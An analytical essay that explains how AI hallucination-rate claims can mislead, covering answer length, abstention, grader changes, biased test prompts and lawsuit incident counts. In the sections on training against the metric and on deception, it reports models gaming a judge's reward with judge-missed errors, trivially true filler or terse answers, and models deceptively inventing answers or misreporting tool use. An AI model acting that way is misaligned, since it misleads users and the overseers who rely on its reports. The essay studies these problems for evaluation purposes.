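Longer answers can cancel out an improvement in accuracy per claim. According to Zieminski, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model's claims are about 23% more likely to be right than GPT-5.4's, but answers containing any error are only 3% less common because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. The 23% presumably refers to a drop in false claims, since a model that was already right more than 81% of the time couldn't be right 23% more often. If errors are rare and independent, about 26% more claims per answer would explain the gap between the two figures.

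GPT-5.5 Instant shows the opposite effect. OpenAI reports the 52.5% and 37.3% reductions in the table, and DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model's responses have roughly 30% fewer words. If OpenAI counted false claims per answer, and if the number of claims fell in proportion to the number of words on these prompts, then the error rate per claim fell by about 32% on the high-stakes prompts and 10% on the flagged ones. If OpenAI already divided by the number of claims, the reported reductions need no adjustment for length.

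Testing on flagged conversations also favors new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. On a test made up only of questions the older model got wrong, the older model will fail every question if it repeats its mistakes, while the newer one will fail 10%. OpenAI took the conversations from users of its "prior models", so how much this helps Astra depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them. The bias especially affects the count of repeated errors, because a new model can avoid the flagged error by making a different one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use. Its text on this test doesn't name the grader or mention whether browsing was on.

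The card for GPT-5.6 Sol contains a second kind of evidence, a forecast of misbehavior. To make it, OpenAI had Sol continue real conversations from GPT-5.5's users and used a judge model to check Sol's reasoning. The forecast included some increases, apparently in fabricated facts, even though Sol made slightly fewer errors on the flagged conversations. OpenAI wasn't worried, because the overall rate was very low and the judge for that category was known to raise many false alarms.

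The most widely quotable figure for Astra seems to measure how often the model misdescribes its own capabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model's "hallucination rate" fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives those numbers as results on an internal fabrication test. It also describes a test of misleading statements about the model's own capabilities, on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to be inaccurate. These are almost certainly the same test, since the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9. The test would cover a model that claims to have a tool it lacks, but it has little bearing on whether the model invents a court case.

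### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic counts correct answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly on a factual test called 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The baseline, Claude Opus 4.6, was right on 41%. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview has more knowledge, but it gave fewer wrong answers only if Opus declined fewer than 32% of the questions.

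Google's FACTS scores have a similar gap because they count only right answers. By those scores, Gemini 3 Pro is more factual than Gemini 2.5 Pro when it answers from memory or with a search tool, but not when it bases its answers on a document.

Developers have the same freedom to choose among outside tests. CodingFleet compared results from Vectara and AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's leaderboard, 9.3% against 12.0%, while Opus had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but The Decoder reports that it did badly on hallucination. Very different mixes of right and wrong answers can give the same net score, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's leading score of 32.9 does not by itself support CodingFleet's reading that it is the best at admitting ignorance.

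### What else can lower the rate

Some of the explanations below are real improvements, and others come from the test. A lower hallucination rate alone can't distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Figure that would reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows more | Accuracy without search when the model has to guess | Mythos Preview's higher accuracy suggests this, though it could still decline |
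| It declines more often | Share of questions declined, next to the share right | gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of SimpleQA |
| Its answers are shorter | Correct claims per answer | gpt-5-main made 5.9, GPT-4o 6.8 |
| Its answers are vaguer | Ratings of how useful and specific the answers are | A model trained on VeriScore, described below |
| It searches the web | Rates for both models with search off | o3's rate on biographies fell from 24.2% to 5.7% |
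| The grader changed | The old model's saved answers, graded again | Possibly GPT-5's fall from 4.5% to 1.1% |
| The prompts are easier | The old model's rate on the new prompts | Possibly the same fall |

To separate the last two causes, a developer has to change one thing at a time. If the new grader gives a different rate for the old answers, the grader caused the difference, because the prompts and the model are the same.

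### A model that learned what to withhold

A mitigation study can report most of these figures, because the researchers have the model before and after the change. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

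Their score, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, is either 1 or 0. They stored up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. A keyword search picks eight passages from those pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer for contradictions with the passages. An answer with no contradictions earns 1, and an answer with any earns 0, whether it has one wrong date or ten.

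"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, of which two decline and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstentions score 1.7 standard deviations above average and the wrong answers 0.6 below. Training then makes the model more likely to abstain on such questions. If the model usually answers a question correctly, right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so training does little to push it toward abstaining. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model also helps preserve the right answers.

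On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model was prompted to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The table's shares of questions answered correctly, and its share of questions declined before training, are calculated from the published figures.

| Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% |
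| Right, out of attempts | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| Right when told to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% |

The last row shows that the model learned almost no new answers. The whole 44-point drop in wrong answers came from withholding, which also lowered right answers by 2.4 points, or about 12% of them. The model chose well what to withhold, since comparing its accuracy with and without the option to decline suggests that it would have got only about 5% of the declined questions right. The trained model scores higher than the untrained one at any error penalty above about 0.05.

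Chen and colleagues describe this in their abstract as 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but the drop is 44.4 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. The abstract's other main figure, a 39.3% reduction for long answers, is relative, so readers can't compare the two directly.

In biographies, the model also withheld claims selectively. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. This is a better tradeoff than gpt-5-main's, but from a much worse starting point. After training, the model's biographies still had a hallucination rate of 45.8%.

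Chen and colleagues also report that the model kept its other abilities. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the quality of answers, went from 54.7 to 53.9, and its average over ten tests rose slightly. They stopped training if the score on any of those ten tests fell by more than 10%, which made a large loss unlikely. The results show that the method can work without damaging the model when someone monitors for damage, but not that it would avoid damage without monitoring.

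### Counting abstentions among the failures

*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) claims "far fewer hallucinations" for a family of six open models designed for Arabic speakers, compared with open models of similar size. Its headline measure is the share of non-correct responses in which the model abstains. If no answers are partly right, this equals 100% minus AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, so it has the same weakness. A model that gets 10 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and declines the rest, would score 80%, higher than the 70% for a model that gets 60 right and 12 wrong.

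The Jais 3 team built each model by adding Arabic training to a fully trained K2 Horizon model of the same size. Comparing Jais 3 with other companies' models can show which hallucinates less, but only a comparison with K2 Horizon can show whether the added training reduced hallucination.

The Jais Team also removed 5.3% of the questions in 15 Arabic test sets after three judge models all found them faulty. One question gave the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32. Removing such questions makes the test fairer, but it usually lowers error rates even if the models don't change, so the baselines also need scores on the cleaned version.

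### Training against the metric

A model trained against a judge can earn more reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that the judge misses. Making errors that the judge misses lowers the recall term in the formula for the judge's observed rate. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The observed rate is 10.8%. If training changes the errors so that the judge catches only half of them, the observed rate falls to 6.8%, a 37% reduction, even though the model makes just as many errors.

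A model can also satisfy the metric with true statements that nobody needs. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, so the model earned more when a larger share of its claims had support. Its hallucination rate on biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to add correct but irrelevant facts and to replace details with general statements that were trivially true. (The AlpacaEval drop is larger than the 10% limit for stopping, so this copy may have trained for longer than the limit should have allowed.)

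In their other experiments, when the reward was a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. When the reward was a judge's rating of overall quality, the average hallucination rate on long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The model also gamed the binary reward when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, writing brief, uninformative answers that made few claims that could be contradicted.

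One safeguard is to score the trained model with a different judge. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge during training, but in the final test they used GPT-4.1 to extract claims and GPT-4.1-mini to check them. The test also measured whether the evidence supported each claim, whereas the reward was based only on contradictions. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from errors that Qwen3-32B misses, though different judges can miss some of the same errors.

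A related problem is that a model trained on situations resembling the test may improve less in other situations. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled tools or missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In similar tests, the share of deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking when the browsing tool was broken, and from 87% to 9% when questions referred to a missing image. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that a model should decline, recall rose only from 44% to 53%. AbstentionBench may be harder, or the training may have carried over only in part.

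Results from the next models slightly support that reading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", where the model followed the format instead of reporting that it had no image.

### Why incidents can rise while rates fall

The number of incidents in a list of court filings with invented citations depends on much more than the model. It is roughly the number of filings written with AI, times the share with an invented citation that the lawyer doesn't remove, times the share of those that somebody notices and records.

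Suppose lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings in one year, 0.4% of those filings contain an invented citation, and courts notice half of them. A tracker would list 200 cases. If use then grows to 500,000 filings a year, the rate falls to 0.1%, and courts notice three quarters of the affected filings, the tracker would list 375. The number of listed cases would almost double even though the rate of invented citations fell by three quarters.

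Such a list can't show how many filings were written with AI's help, because nobody has a reason to record that help when the citations are real. It also lags behind the newest models, since a ruling may concern a filing from months earlier, which the lawyer may have written with an old or free model. The count is good evidence that invented citations still reach courts, but it can't reliably show whether the newest models invent fewer.

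A low rate can also produce many incidents. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, slightly less than GPT-5. Deception here includes inventing facts and citations, as well as other behavior such as making false statements about using tools. At that rate, a million answers would include 16,000 deceptive ones. If the number of answers doubled, the number of deceptive ones would rise unless the rate fell by at least half.

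### What a credible claim should report

The table lists the minimum information readers need to judge a claim and applies it to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking with o3 on ChatGPT prompts.

| What to report | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Both models' rates on the same prompts, with the unit and denominator | 4.5% and 12.7% of claims, 4.8% and 22.0% of answers |
| The cost in correct information, and how often each model declined | 7.2 and 7.7 correct claims per answer, but no abstention rates |
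| Results for both models with search off | Only for other prompts |
| The grader's missed errors and false alarms for each model | A single figure, 75% agreement with people |
| Whether the grader, or one like it, took part in training | No statement in the section on hallucinations |
| How many prompts there were, how OpenAI chose them, and the margin of error | "Representative" prompts, without a number or a margin |

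The 75% agreement rate is hard to use. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. But the grader flagged less than 13% of any model's claims, so flags that people rejected can't account for most of a 25% disagreement rate in a random sample. The sample probably contained more flagged claims than usual, in which case the grader's agreement with people on ordinary claims could be much higher.

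Even so, neither grader error nor chance easily explains the main result. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of true claims from both models and caught nearly every false one, the real reduction in false claims would be about 77%, larger than the published 65%. The grader's mistakes could create the improvement only if they favored gpt-5-thinking. Chance is unlikely because 200 independent prompts per model would be enough to separate 4.8% from 22.0%.

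OpenAI's figures are good evidence that gpt-5-thinking, with search, gave far fewer seriously wrong answers to typical ChatGPT prompts in 2025 than o3 did. But they only weakly support the claim that it contained more factual knowledge, because its accuracy on SimpleQA without search was just one percentage point higher.
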